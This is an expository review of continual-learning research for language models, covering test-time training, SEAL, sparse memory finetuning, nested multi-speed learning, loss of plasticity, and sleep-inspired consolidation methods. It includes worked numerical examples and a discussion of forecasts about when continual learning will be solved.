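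Ordinary reinforcement learning raises the average score, but a discovery needs only one outstanding attempt. TTT-Discover therefore calculates the advantage of an attempt with reward *R* by dividing e^(*βR*) by the average of that quantity over all the attempts, then subtracting 1. If three attempts score 1, 2 and 3, subtracting their average score gives advantages of −1, 0 and +1. TTT-Discover's formula with *β* at 2 gives −0.95, −0.65 and +1.60, so the update discourages the middle attempt as well as the worst. The method adjusts *β* during training, because a large value makes the early steps unstable, and adds a penalty for moving too far from the original model.

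In one chip-code competition, TTT-Discover's best result ran in 1,161 microseconds, compared with 1,371 for the best human entry and 5,390 for the best of 25,600 independent attempts by the model with its original weights. TTT-Discover also improved the known bound on a problem that Paul Erdős posed in 1955, from 0.380924 to 0.380876, where lower is better. The best of 25,600 independent attempts with the original weights reached 0.380906, which would also have been a record. TTT-Discover did not significantly beat the best human entries in a second chip-code contest, and it only tied the best known results for packing circles into a square. On one mathematical inequality, it did worse than AlphaEvolve, a Google system that searches for solutions with frozen models.

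These results show that learning in the weights beats making the same number of attempts without learning. They are weaker evidence that it beats learning from context, because a model making independent attempts has no access to its earlier ones. The researchers also tested OpenEvolve, an open version of AlphaEvolve that puts past attempts into the prompt, and it did worse on all three of the mathematical problems they tried it on. But its prompts grew so long that many replies were cut off.

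Yuksekgonul and colleagues treat the trained model as a means to one solution, so it doesn't need to be good on average or at anything else. The lasting result is the chip code or mathematical construction, which someone can save in a file and give to a different model.

### What happens to the change afterwards

All these systems use gradient descent or a close relative of it, and all benefit at least somewhat from changing their weights during use. If premise 3 means that gradient-trained systems cannot do this at all, it is false. But premise 1 requires lasting knowledge and skill, and most of these changes do not last. TTT-NTP restores the original weights after every test item, and In-Place TTT does so at the end of every document. If a user told an assistant built this way on Monday that the first quarter starts in April, its weights would change that day, but by Tuesday it would again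 assume that the quarter starts in January.

This can be read as showing that changing weights and reading a context are no longer distinct. Fast weights and the KV cache both hold information about the current input and are discarded with it. Tandon and colleagues point out that ordinary attention is a special case of test-time training in which the memory keeps every key-value pair instead of blending them. The theorem by Dherin and colleagues supports the same reading, because it describes the effect of context as a change to the weights. Anyone who says fast weights don't count as learning because the change is temporary is objecting to forgetting, not to frozen weights.

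The other reading is that these methods don't solve the hard problem, which is retaining what the model learns. Chen and colleagues rank the ways systems improve during use by how long the improvement lasts. Revisions to an answer last until the task ends and test-time weight updates currently last for a session, while changes to notes, skill files and other software around the model can accumulate indefinitely.

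The first reading counts against premise 2, and the second is a reason to doubt that test-time training has already refuted premise 3. Both readings can be true, but the second matters more to someone who wants an assistant to get better at a job.

Developers reset the weights partly because test questions are supposed to be independent of one another. Feng and colleagues reset theirs to keep information in one document from leaking into the next, and a company would have to keep one customer's information separate from another's. None of these reasons comes from a limit of gradient descent, and keeping the changes sometimes helps. Tandon and colleagues cite an experiment in which a robot arm adapted to the video of its workstation and improved much more when its weights carried over from one step to the next.

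A company could save each user's fast weights overnight. A version of TTT-E2E with 760 million weights has 88 million fast weights, which would take up 176 megabytes at two bytes each. But saving them would not be enough, because the saved weights would help later only if they still held what the model had learned months before. The outer training prepared the model for one document of at most 128,000 tokens, not for a year of unrelated conversations, and the model had usually lost the hidden number well before the end of a single document. Nested Learning, a related approach, updates different parts of a network at different rates, and Tandon and colleagues suggest letting a model train on its own review of earlier passages.

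## Keeping what is learned in use by changing weights for good

A program can make a weight change last by not restoring the old weights. Suppose the assistant's software takes a few gradient steps on Monday's correction and saves the result. For this to count as useful learning, the assistant must learn the start of the financial year from one sentence, apply it to new requests, such as a question about the deadline for the third-quarter report, and keep what it knew before, from French grammar to the financial years of other companies. It must also continue to do all this after a thousand more corrections. Several methods now meet one or two of these four requirements in small models, but none has clearly met them all.

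### Writing out the lesson before learning it

A model learns surprisingly little from gradient descent on a single plain statement. In *Self-Adapting Language Models*, Zweiger, Pari and colleagues (2025) asked Qwen2.5-7B, a model with about 7 billion weights, questions about short passages from a reading test without showing it the passages. It answered 32.7% correctly from general knowledge or guesswork, and 33.5% after training on the relevant passage.

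The score rose to 39.7% when the model wrote out some implications of the passage and trained on those too. For the financial year, these might be that the first quarter runs from April to June and that the books close at the end of March. This helps because a model trained on a fact in one wording often cannot use it when it is worded differently, like the models that could name a person's composition but not its composer.

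Zweiger and colleagues' method, SEAL, trains the model to write more useful implications. The model writes five versions for each passage. SEAL trains a separate adapter on each version and tests it with questions about the passage. It then trains the model to write implications like those in the version that helped most. After two rounds of 50 passages each, training on the model's own implications brought the score to 47.0%, slightly above the 46.3% from implications written by the much larger GPT-4.1.

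When the model had to learn 200 passages together, it answered 43.8% of the questions correctly, compared with 41.0% for the same procedure without the practice in writing. The benefit of that practice fell from 7.3 points to 2.8. In both cases the model missed more than half the questions, although the researchers had chosen passages it could easily understand when the text was in its context. For such facts, saving the passages and putting them in the context would have worked better.

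SEAL can also choose how to train. In a test on ARC puzzles, a 1-billion-weight model chose which rotations and other variations of a puzzle to train on, and at what learning rate. It produced five training plans for each of eight new puzzles, and 29 of the 40 plans (72.5%) led to a correct answer, compared with 8 of 40 before it had learned to make such plans. But the researchers had picked puzzles they knew the model could solve with the right plan, so the result is weak evidence of how well it would do on ARC in general.

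SEAL does worst on the requirement that learning continue for many rounds. When the model learned passages one after another, its answers about the earlier ones gradually got worse. Zweiger and colleagues had included nothing to prevent this. The method is also slow, since testing one set of implications takes 30 to 45 seconds. It also needs questions with known answers, which a user who mentions April in passing doesn't supply. The researchers suggest that the model could write its own questions while it can still see the original text.

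### Changing only the weights that a fact needs

Forgetting happens because old and new knowledge share weights, so one remedy is to make them share fewer. Lin, Zettlemoyer and colleagues (2025), in *Continual Learning via Sparse Memory Finetuning*, replaced part of one layer in a model of 1.3 billion weights with a memory of a million slots. Each slot holds 1,024 numbers, and the model reads only 128 slots for each token. To teach the model a fact, a program updates the slots that the fact uses heavily and other text uses rarely. It gives each slot the score

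share of current reads · log((*B* + 1)/(*b* + 1))

Here *B* is the number of batches of ordinary text used for comparison, 1,000 in the main experiments, and *b* is the number of those batches in which the model read the slot. The program updates the 500 slots with the highest scores. A slot that helps with grammar might account for 2% of the current reads but be read in all 1,000 batches. Its score is 0.02 · log(1001/1001) = 0, so the program does not update it. A slot with 0.5% of the current reads that is read in only nine batches scores 0.005 · log(1001/10), or about 0.023.

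The researchers taught the model 1,000 trivia facts in sequence, rewording each one many times. For example, updating 25 slots was enough for it to answer that the cat in the British sitcom *Rising Damp* was called Vienna. After all 1,000 facts, its score on NaturalQuestions, a separate set of general questions, had fallen by 11%. Training an adapter on the same facts lowered the score by 71%, and training all the weights lowered it by 89%.

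These percentages exaggerate the size of the losses, because the ordinary model started at only about 0.14 out of 1 on NaturalQuestions. The optimizer also accounts for part of the difference. Lin and colleagues used plain gradient descent for the memory slots, but for the other methods they used a version that adjusts the step size for each weight, because those methods learned more that way. With plain gradient descent, an adapter lost only about a third of its NaturalQuestions score. But it also learned less, scoring 0.58 on the trivia compared with above 0.7 for the sparse method, so the sparse method still gave the better trade-off.

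Lin and colleagues tested their method only on facts, and they acknowledge that looking facts up is the natural solution today. They hope the method will extend to abilities such as programming, where it is harder to say what an agent should look up, but this is uncertain. A cat's name can be stored in a few slots used for nothing else, but better judgement about code might require changing slots that the model uses all the time, and the method protects those from change.

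Developers may be able to use this approach without pretraining a new model. *Improving Sparse Memory Finetuning* (2026) adds memory layers to already-trained models and reports fast learning with little forgetting on two sets of factual questions. Training all the weights on the same material taught the models less and badly damaged their mathematical reasoning.

### Learning from the model's own answers

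When a model learns a skill, the choice of training examples can matter more than the choice of which weights to change. In *RL's Razor*, Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025) trained a language model with 3 billion weights on mathematics, chemistry questions and tool use, and a robot model with 7 billion weights on picking up a can. For each task they trained dozens of copies with different settings, some on example answers and others by reinforcement learning. The copies trained by reinforcement learning kept their scores on unrelated tests almost unchanged. The copies trained on example answers could reach similar scores on the new task, but only by losing old abilities, and in mathematics even a small gain came with a sharp loss.

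The explanation Shenfeld and colleagues propose is that reinforcement learning changes the model's answers less. They demonstrated it in a toy task where a network sees a handwritten digit and has to show whether it is even or odd by naming any digit of the right kind. Suppose that for a certain even digit the network answers "4" 60% of the time, "8" 30% of the time and "7" 10% of the time. If every training example for even digits says "8", the probabilities might become 1%, 98% and 1%. Reinforcement learning rewards "4" and "8" equally, so it might lead to 66%, 33% and 1%. Both networks are now right 99% of the time, but one has moved much further from where it started. A standard measure of this distance is the KL divergence:

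KL = Σ *p*(old) · log(*p*(old)/*p*(new))

The sum over all possible answers is about 2.33 for the network trained on examples and 0.14 for the one trained by reinforcement learning.

In the toy task, a curve based on this distance accounted for 96% of the variation in forgetting, whichever way the network had been trained. For the language models, the figure was 71%. The researchers then worked out which labels would make the toy network fully accurate while moving it least. Training on those labels caused even less forgetting than reinforcement learning. Reinforcement learning's advantage therefore comes from the answers a model trains on, and developers can get much of it by fine-tuning a model on answers close to its own.

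*Retaining by Doing* (2025) confirms that reinforcement learning causes less forgetting, and that fine-tuning on answers produced by reinforcement learning also reduces it. The paper gives weaker support to the explanation that forgetting depends on KL divergence. Across its models and tasks, the correlation between the two was only 0.52, so a straight-line fit would account for about a quarter of the variation, and a larger divergence did not always mean more forgetting. The advice to use these methods seems sound, though nobody fully understands why they work.

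Training a model on its own answers is a poor way to teach it something it would never say, because a model that never guesses "Vienna" is never rewarded for it. One recent approach, which Hou and colleagues list as on-policy self-distillation, tries to get around this. Typically, one copy of the model has the lesson in its context and grades, token by token, the answers of another copy that doesn't have the lesson. The second copy still learns from its own answers, but with guidance it could not have found by chance. If this worked reliably over a long period, it would turn what a model learns from its context into lasting changes to its weights. Shenfeld and colleagues' experiments do not show that it works over a long period, because each one ended after the model was taught a single new task.

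### Several speeds of learning

An assistant that learns for years needs to pick up some things within a minute and protect others for a decade. Behrouz, Razaviyayn and colleagues (2025), in *Nested Learning*, point out that a transformer offers only the two extremes. Attention adapts to every new token but keeps nothing once the context is gone, while the layers that store most of the model's knowledge keep everything and never change in use. Their design, Hope, adds groups of weights that change at speeds in between. Each group waits for a fixed number of tokens *C*, then makes a single update:

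*θ* ← *θ* − *η* · (sum of the gradients over the last *C* tokens)

A model might have three groups of weights that update every thousand, hundred thousand and ten million tokens. The fastest would store Monday's correction during the conversation but might soon overwrite it. The slowest would add up the gradients from months of conversations, so a fact that came up every week would affect it far more than one mentioned once. If new material damages a faster group, a slower one may still hold the old knowledge. In some versions, the slower group also helps set the faster one's starting weights, so lost knowledge can return.

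Behrouz and colleagues tested a version of this on Llama 3 models with 3 and 8 billion weights. They turned the models' existing layers into groups that update at different speeds and trained them on another 15 billion tokens. The models then sorted text into categories that arrived a few at a time, including 150 kinds of customer request and 77 kinds of banking question. They were more accurate than ordinary Llama models that had the same extra training and relied on their context. They also beat an older method that penalises changes to weights that mattered for earlier tasks. In another experiment, models learned to translate Manchu and then Kalamang, which both have very little written material. An ordinary model lost much of the first language when it learned the second, but a version with three update speeds kept nearly all of it.

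These results measure forgetting over one stretch of text, and the benefit may not last beyond it. In one version of the design, each group returns to its starting weights at the end of its period. Behrouz and colleagues accept that what a model learns will disappear unless something transfers it to a slower group. They modelled the brain's rapid strengthening of new memories but left out the slower process that replays those memories during sleep. Google researchers have used replay in a separate method.

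Other researchers were less impressed than the enthusiasts on social media. Bing Liu, who co-wrote a textbook on continual learning, told Transformer that the idea wasn't new and probably just made models "forget a little bit less". He noted that people still choose and prepare the data, whereas a person at work has to notice what is worth learning. The roboticist Chris Paxton thought Hope was far from useful beyond toy tasks, given that the models built from scratch had at most 1.3 billion weights. When an investor asked Behrouz whether his results might be enough for continual learning, he said they might be, but he doubted it.

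### Networks that can no longer learn

Even if it doesn't matter whether a network forgets old tasks, it may eventually have trouble learning new ones. Shibhansh Dohare, Sutton and colleagues showed this in *Nature* in 2024 and in an earlier version, *Maintaining Plasticity in Deep Continual Learning* (2023). They trained a network to tell two kinds of object apart in photographs, then trained it on a new pair, and so on for thousands of pairs. In the earlier paper, the network got 89% of test images right on an early pair but only 77% on the 2,000th, about as well as a network with no hidden layers. The later pairs were no harder. They call this loss of plasticity, and they also found it in a simulated walking robot when they kept changing how slippery the floor was.

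One cause is that some of the network's units stop responding. Many networks use units that output zero whenever their weighted sum is negative. Suppose a unit's weighted sum is 2*x* − 1 for inputs between 0 and 1, and updates change it to 2*x* − 5. The sum is now negative for every input, so the output is always zero. The gradient for the unit's weights is also zero, so gradient descent cannot change them. As more units stop responding, the network has fewer left to learn with. The researchers also found that the weights grew larger and the remaining units became more alike.

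Their remedy, continual backpropagation, keeps ordinary gradient descent but occasionally replaces a unit that contributes little. The program tracks how much each unit contributes to the units it feeds. Every so often, it picks one of the least useful and gives it new random input weights. It sets the unit's output weights to zero so that the replacement doesn't disturb the network's answers, and protects the new unit from being replaced for a while to give it time to become useful. After thousands of tasks, the network could still learn new pairs well.

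The *Nature* paper concludes that to keep learning, a network needs both gradient descent and a random component that does not follow gradients. This counts against pure gradient descent over very long periods, but it gives little support to the strong conclusion of the incompatibility argument. Developers already start every network with random weights, and continual backpropagation only repeats that step on a small scale during training. In these experiments, that small change fixes the problem.

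It does not fix forgetting, and the experiments did not test for forgetting, since they scored the network only on each new pair of objects. To address forgetting, Sutton proposes in his interview with Sequoia Capital that every weight have its own step size, learned from experience, so that most weights barely change when a new example arrives.

A linear network with two weights shows why giving each weight its own step size can help. Suppose both weights are 1, so the network correctly answers 1 to the input (1, 0). It then has to learn to answer 3 to the input (1, 1), for which it gives 2. With a step size of 0.5 for both weights, one step moves them to (1.5, 1.5). The new answer is right, but the answer to (1, 0) is now 1.5. With step sizes of 0 and 1, the weights become (1, 2), and both answers are right.

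It is hard to tell which weights to protect. Sutton published a rule for this in 1992 that raises a weight's step size when the weight's recent changes keep pointing the same way and lowers it when they cancel out. The rule applies gradient descent to the step sizes, so this part of his proposal also relies on the technique rejected in the strong conclusion. He and Javed hope to combine learned step sizes with a supply of new units over the next couple of years. They have not published evidence that the combination prevents forgetting in a large language model.

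### The size of the experiments

The largest K2-Horizon model has nearly 50 times as many weights as the largest language model in the main experiments on these methods:

| Method | Largest language model | What it learned in sequence | Old abilities afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| SEAL | 7 billion weights | a series of passages | gradual loss |
| Sparse memory fine-tuning | 1.3 billion | 1,000 facts | small loss |
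| Reinforcement learning | 3 billion | one new task | almost no loss |
| Hope | 8 billion | up to 150 categories | less loss than with rival methods |
| Continual backpropagation | none | thousands of image tasks | not measured |

The length of the tests is more worrying than the size of the models, which may not be the main obstacle because companies already use reinforcement learning on very large models. In the longest sequence of tasks, the networks never had to remember earlier ones, and the language models learned at most a few thousand items of one kind. Nobody has published a test in which a large model learns facts and skills from one person for a year and can still do everything it could at the start.

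The experiments with Llama count somewhat against Javed's view that developers would have to start again with a new model. Behrouz and colleagues converted an 8-billion-weight model using about a thousandth as much text as Meta had used to train it. But in these experiments the converted model mainly had to remember categories. Javed could reply that the model had acquired a better memory but had not learned which of its weights should change when it acquires a skill.

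### Updates from users

Cursor already updates models from what its users do, and it avoids some of these difficulties by pooling the users. Its post on Cursor Tab explains the reward with an example. An accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one costs 0.25, and showing nothing earns zero. If the chance that a programmer accepts a suggestion is *p*, the expected reward for showing it is

0.75*p* − 0.25(1 − *p*) = *p* − 0.25

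The model therefore does best to make a suggestion only when *p* is above a quarter. This fits the company's report that the trained model made fewer suggestions and that programmers accepted more of them. Quick updates matter because this kind of training works best on suggestions from the current model. Shenfeld and colleagues found little forgetting under the same condition.

Javed believes Cursor has updated Composer, its model for longer programming tasks, in a similar way. He thinks this works only because so many people supply data at once. A large batch from thousands of programmers covers many kinds of work, so an update is less likely to ruin one ability while improving another. Most learners have a single stream of experience, and he says updating a whole model on one example at a time destroys much of what it knew.

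Pooling also makes the model worse for users with unusual needs. Suppose nine companies in ten start their financial year in January. If a shared assistant assumes January, nine users in ten accept the answer and one corrects it, so training on the pooled reactions makes the assistant more likely to assume January. A user whose year starts in April is worse off, even though the model has learned correctly from its users as a group. A personal adapter could solve this, but it would have to learn from one person's data, which Cursor's method avoids.

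The large laboratories update their main models much less often and, as far as outsiders know, also pool what they learn from use. An update takes less training than Transformer implies when it describes the process as retraining a model on everything it already knew plus the new material. According to Hou and colleagues, one group kept training models with 405 million and 10 billion weights on new text, and the models performed almost as well as before on the old text. The group raised the learning rate again, which developers normally lower towards the end of training, and mixed in a small amount of the original data.

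Successive rounds of fine-tuning are harder to manage, because each can undo some of what the previous one taught, including when to refuse a request. But part of the loss may be superficial. Hou and colleagues cite a study in which models had kept the underlying knowledge and only stopped applying it to a certain kind of task. Freezing the lowest layers during training largely prevented this.

A company could shorten the cycle to a month and train each new version on its users' successful sessions. The blog post *Continual Learning is not Continual Midtraining* argues that this would produce very strong programming models but would not automate whole jobs. The model would understand programming better in general but would not know what happened in a particular project last week, because that information exists only in the temporary state of a conversation. The weights would indeed lack that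 information, but a product can keep it in notes, so monthly training and notes together would cover more of the job than either does alone. They would still leave out the skill an assistant could have built up from one person's work.

### The forecasts for 2026

According to Transformer, Amodei said in August 2025 that Anthropic had some evidence that continual learning was another problem "not as difficult as it seems". Sholto Douglas, an Anthropic researcher, predicted that it would be solved "in a satisfying way" in 2026. Both work for a company that benefits from optimism about AI, but they may have seen results that outsiders haven't.

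By late 2026, no large laboratory appears to have announced a general assistant that learns from each user by permanently changing its weights. Cursor's shared updates existed before Douglas made his forecast. In an August 2026 survey, Hou and colleagues still describe agents that keep improving after release as something yet to be built. By the standard of lasting weight changes, the forecast has not come true, unless a company has solved the problem and kept the solution private.

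Douglas may not have meant changes to the weights. Nathan Lambert, a researcher at the Allen Institute for AI, expects that larger systems with better context will become indistinguishable from people who learn, without any special algorithm. Astra could be cited in support, since it worked out unfamiliar games with frozen weights and kept its own notes. If Douglas's forecast includes this kind of learning, it looks much better, although keeping notes for one game is far less than improving at a job for a year.

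Amodei's weaker claim has held up better. In 2025 many researchers thought catastrophic forgetting was almost inevitable, but several fairly simple changes to training have since greatly reduced it in small tests. Learning from one person's scattered and mostly ungraded experience remains difficult, and there is little public evidence that it is easier than it seems.

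## Sleep and waking as a model for machine learning

People learn for decades from scattered and mostly ungraded experience, which none of these methods has yet managed to do. They also spend about a third of their lives asleep, taking in almost nothing from outside, and sleep often helps them remember what they learned the day before. If brains also separate learning from use, the separation in AI systems looks less like a defect. Whether brains do this depends on how much they learn while awake and what they do with it during sleep.

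### A fast store and a slow one

In 1995 James McClelland, Bruce McNaughton and Randall O'Reilly proposed the theory of complementary learning systems, which explains why a brain might need two kinds of memory. The theory starts from catastrophic forgetting, which they demonstrated in a small artificial network that had learned facts about plants and animals, such as that a robin is a bird and can fly. They then taught the network about the penguin, a bird that swims and cannot fly. Training on the penguin alone was quick but damaged the network's knowledge of other animals. Mixing the penguin in with the old examples took longer but did little damage.

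A slow learner therefore needs something to store the penguin example until the learner has seen it often enough. In the theory, the hippocampus does this. It records an experience at once and gives similar experiences distinct patterns so that they interfere less. Later it reactivates the experience many times, interleaved with others, and each time the neocortex, the outer part of the brain that holds most general knowledge, changes slightly. Neuroscientists call this reactivation "replay" and the gradual move from the short-lived store to the long-lived one "consolidation". If each replay removed 2% of the neocortex's remaining error, halving the error would take about 35 replays and removing 90% of it would take about 114.

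The theory fits the case of H.M., who kept his childhood memories after losing much of his hippocampus but could hardly form new ones. Researchers still disagree about whether the transfer is ever complete. Some think detailed memories of particular events always depend on the hippocampus, and only general knowledge becomes independent of it.

### Evidence from rats and a card game

The best evidence for replay comes from rats. Some cells in a rat's hippocampus fire only when the animal is in a particular place. In 1994 Matthew Wilson and McNaughton reported that cells that fired together while a rat explored were more likely to fire together in the sleep afterward than in the sleep before. Later recordings showed whole sequences of firing recurring in the same order but much faster, with several seconds of activity replayed in a fraction of a second. In 2007 Daoyun Ji and Wilson found coordinated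 replay in the hippocampus and the visual cortex, which we would expect if one region were training the other.

Recordings alone can't show that replay helps learning. In 2009 Gabrielle Girardeau and colleagues tested whether it does in rats sleeping after practice in a maze where only some arms held food. They used electrical stimulation to interrupt the short bursts of hippocampal activity in which most replay occurs. These rats learned the maze more slowly than rats that got the same stimulation slightly later, outside the bursts.

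Researchers can prompt a memory in sleeping people instead of blocking it. Björn Rasch and colleagues (2007) had volunteers learn the positions of matching cards while smelling a rose scent. On some nights the researchers released the scent again during slow-wave sleep, the deepest stage. The volunteers then remembered 97% of the positions they had known before bed, compared with 86% on nights without the scent. The scent made no difference when released during REM sleep, the stage with the most vivid dreams, or while the volunteers were awake.

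Most effects of this kind are smaller. In 2020 Xiaoqing Hu and colleagues combined many experiments that prompted memories during sleep and found an average benefit of 0.29 standard deviations. This means that someone who got the prompts would score higher than someone who didn't roughly 58% of the time. Many early experiments on sleep and memory had few participants, and journals are more likely to publish positive results, so the literature probably exaggerates the benefit.

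Neuroscientists also dispute what sleep contributes. It may help memory partly because a sleeper learns nothing new that could interfere. Michaela Dewar and colleagues found in 2012 that people remembered a story better a week later if they had rested quietly for ten minutes after hearing it rather than played a game. Giulio Tononi and Chiara Cirelli argue that sleep mainly serves to weaken synapses, the connections between neurons, after too many of them have strengthened during the day. The role of dreaming is least certain. Some antidepressants nearly abolish REM sleep without causing obvious memory problems.

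### Training as sleep

One way to apply this to AI is to treat training as a model's sleep and inference as its waking hours. Sleepers and models in training are both unavailable for work, and both are undergoing changes that will matter later. But the analogy fails in three ways.

People's synapses change while they are awake. Rasch's volunteers had to learn the cards before they could consolidate them. *Language Models Need Sleep* (Behrouz, Hashemi and colleagues, 2026) cites evidence that consolidation begins right after learning, while people are still awake, and that sleep adds a slower stage. Replay also happens during waking. In 2006 David Foster and Wilson found that rats pausing after a run replayed the sequence in reverse order.

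People also sleep every day, whereas the August 2025 snapshot of GPT-5 runs for sixteen months without retaining anything from that use, and then a different, better-trained model replaces it.

Finally, the sleeping brain processes the sleeper's own experience, with almost no outside input. Pretraining is the opposite, since the model takes in text written by others, and more of it than at any other time. Reinforcement learning is closer to sleep because the model trains on its own attempts, but engineers choose the tasks, and the attempts aren't the work the model later does for users.

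### The context as a day's memory

Karpathy proposed a better comparison in his interview with Patel. He compares his waking day to building up a context window. When he sleeps, he suggests, the window disappears and some process distils part of it into his brain's weights. He says language models have no equivalent. He imagines a phase in which a model goes over what happened, writes practice material about it, and trains on it. The result might be a small set of weights for each person, such as an adapter.

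Patel's figures show how drastic this distillation would have to be. Llama 3 70B was trained on about 15 trillion tokens, so its 70 billion weights can store roughly 0.07 bits per token. When the same model reads a token in its context, its KV cache grows by about 320 kilobytes, some 35 million times as much. Karpathy accordingly calls the knowledge in the weights a "hazy recollection" and the context a working memory. Moving the context into the weights would mean discarding nearly all of it, and would require a good way of choosing what to keep.

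The comparison is inexact. The hippocampus stores the day's experiences by changing its synapses and can keep them for weeks, whereas a context changes no weights and usually disappears when the session ends. Karpathy himself is unsure what part of a language model would correspond to the hippocampus. Fast weights are a closer match to it than the KV cache. Still, the comparison identifies a specific missing step that engineers can try to build.

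### Older machines that sleep

Researchers have tried to model machine learning on sleep and waking since the 1990s. In the wake-sleep algorithm, which Geoffrey Hinton, Peter Dayan, Brendan Frey and Radford Neal published in 1995, a network has one set of weights for recognising images and another for generating them. In the wake phase, the network receives a real image, such as a handwritten 7. The recognition weights turn the image into an internal description, and the program adjusts the generating weights to reproduce the image from that description. In the sleep phase, the generating weights produce an image from a known description, and the program adjusts the recognition weights to recover that description. Weights therefore change in both phases. But the algorithm is meant for learning from unlabelled data, and it doesn't protect old memories.

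Experience replay does more to reduce forgetting. Long-Ji Lin described it in 1992, and the deep Q-network made it famous. That program stored its most recent million frames of play and kept training on small random samples of them, which mixed old and new experience, as in the example of the penguin and the robin. It had no separate sleep phase, because it trained again after every few moves. The drawback is that the program has to store the raw experience, which for an assistant would mean its users' conversations.

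Timothy Tadros and colleagues (2022) found a way to do without stored data. After their network learned each new task, they put it through a sleep phase, feeding it random noise that resembled its average input. During this phase, a connection became stronger when the units at both ends fired, and weaker when the receiving unit fired without the sending one. The network learned handwritten digits two at a time. With ordinary training, it retained only the last pair and scored about 20% on all ten digits. With the sleep phases it reached nearly 50%, evidently because the noise reactivated some of the old knowledge still in the weights. A network trained on all ten digits together easily gets above 95%.

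A recent design also copies the speed of replay. *SHARP* (Dey, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) stacks several memory layers, each of which passes only every second state (in one setting) to the layer above. While the network is awake, the upper layers have to wait for new input. While it sleeps, the bottom layer replays experiences it has marked as important without that wait, so the layer above covers eight inputs in four steps. The bottom layer and the parts that make predictions learn while the network is awake, and the upper memory layers learn only during sleep. On two collections of text, the network kept learning from new passages and remained better at predicting old ones than comparable recurrent networks. The networks were small, but of all the machine versions, this one comes closest to the pattern in animals, because it learns in both phases and each phase has a different function.

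### Moving memories into new weights

*Language Models Need Sleep* comes closest to the step Karpathy described. It builds on Hope, the design in which groups of weights update at different speeds. Each update of a fast group can overwrite something that no slower group has learned yet, so Behrouz and colleagues have the model sleep just before such an update.

Suppose the fast group updates every thousand tokens and the next one every ten thousand. When the thousandth token arrives, the program works out the fast group's new weights but doesn't apply them yet. It activates a small set of unused weights in the slower group and trains only these, until the model with the updated fast group gives much the same answers as before the update. The program makes the fast group's update permanent only after this training. This happens ten times before the slower group makes an update of its own.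 Afterwards the program clears any extra weights that the fast group received from a still faster one, so they can be reused. Old knowledge is safe during the process because the weights that hold it don't change.

The training has two parts. In one, the new version writes text and the old version grades it token by token. In the other, the new version has to continue a text that the old one wrote, and earns a reward:

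*r* = *γ* · *r*(meaning) + (1 − *γ*) · *r*(wording)

The reward for meaning is 1 if a separate model judges that the two continuations mean the same, and 0 otherwise. The reward for wording is 1 minus the share of tokens that would have to change, or 0 if the texts differ too much. Suppose the old version wrote "the year starts in April" and the new one writes "the year starts in May". If each word is a token, one of five differs, so the reward for wording is 0.8, but the reward for meaning is 0. With *γ* at 0.5, the total is 0.4.

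The stage after consolidation, called dreaming, extends SEAL's method of training a model to write useful practice texts. While the model writes, the program also switches on a randomly chosen part of the network unrelated to the topic, which is intended to help find connections between distant subjects. The program then tries out only the texts that would change the weights most, plus a few random ones.

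The clearest test of the whole method is the reading test from the SEAL experiments, in which a model trains on passages and then answers questions without seeing them. The figures are percentages of correct answers:

| Method | One passage | 200 passages |
|---|---|---|
| No training | 31.9 | 31.9 |
| Training on the passages alone | 33.4 | 32.0 |
| SEAL | 46.7 | 43.2 |
| Sleep without dreaming | 35.7 | 36.2 |
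| Full method with four update speeds | 48.9 | 46.2 |

Most of the gain comes from dreaming, and SEAL already had most of that. Consolidation on its own adds 2.3 points over plain training for one passage and 4.2 points for 200 passages. It probably helps more with 200 because the model has more passages to confuse with one another. With the full method, the model still gets more than half the questions wrong.

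On ARC puzzles, the method succeeded in 32 of 40 attempts, compared with 29 for SEAL. In mathematics, Behrouz and colleagues compared it with several other ways of training two Qwen models. The 8-billion-weight model scored 79.2% on the 2024 AIME, a school competition with 30 problems, up from 73.8% before training. The best rival method scored 76.6%, a difference of less than one problem. Without the newly activated weights, the model scored 78.2%. These results show little about forgetting, because the model learned only one kind of task.

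The tests of learning in sequence are more relevant, but Behrouz and colleagues left dreaming out of them. As in the Hope experiments, Llama models sorted text into categories that arrived in stages. They did best with the sleep phase on all three collections of text, ahead of Hope without it. The test with Manchu and Kalamang gave much the same result as it had for Hope, and with ordinary fine-tuning the model lost at least one of the two languages. On artificial questions about very long texts, the model stayed accurate up to ten million tokens, while rival small models declined beyond about a million. It could do this only after fine-tuning on that kind of question.

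The method's computing needs are harder to judge. For the same number of training steps, it takes about four times as much computation as fine-tuning, but the researchers report that fine-tuning needed 3.6 to 4.8 times as long to reach the same mathematics scores. They don't say how much computation each sleep phase would take for a large assistant with real users.

Google Research (2026) published a post about the method, *The sleep framework*, on October 27, and people on social media took it to mean that the model makes itself smarter. According to Search Engine Journal, the post states that the method works within a fixed architecture and under training rules set by people. The "new" weights are there from the start but stay switched off until they are used in a sleep phase. The magazine's columnist also cautions that Google hasn't said whether it will use the method in a product, that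 nobody outside the team has replicated the results, and that the new facts came from documents, not from conversations with users.

The supply of unused weights may also run out. A fast group can clear its extra weights after transferring their contents to a slower group, but the slowest group has nowhere to transfer its own. After years of use, it would presumably have to overwrite old knowledge or stop storing new knowledge.

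### Thinking longer before the context goes

Two papers from another group use the word sleep for something more modest. *Do Language Models Need Sleep?* (Lee, McLeish and colleagues, 2026) starts from models that combine attention with fast weights. Such a model normally gets one pass over the text to store what it needs in the fast weights before the context fills up. Here, when the context is full, the model stops and goes over the same text several times, refining the fast weights on each pass, before the software clears the context. It learns how to use the extra passes during training, before release. After sleep, it has to answer each question in a single pass.

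One test uses Rule 110, a simple procedure for rewriting a row of zeros and ones. A digit becomes 1 if it or its right-hand neighbour is 1, unless it and both its neighbours are all 1. Nobody knows a general shortcut for finding the result after many steps. The model reads four rows of 24 digits, loses each from its context in turn, and then has to give the first digit of every row after 32 rewrites. With one pass it got about 10% of the exercises right, which is close to guessing. With two passes it got about 20%, and with three or four over 30%. The amount to remember was the same in each case, so the extra passes helped by giving the model more time to compute.

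In a second test, the model reads a scrambled list of links such as "b leads to a" and later has to say where a path leads after several steps. Models with one pass made little progress on questions of four or more steps, and only the model with four passes began to learn sixteen-step questions. This test matches the Monday and Tuesday case fairly well, because the model doesn't know while reading which question will come. Lee and colleagues also fine-tuned two existing language models on arithmetic problems hidden in long texts. With four passes instead of one, the score of a model with 1.4 billion weights rose from 41.9% to 61.5% on problems with six operations, and from 21.0% to 27.2% on problems with eight. Here the question came before the text, so the model knew what to look for.

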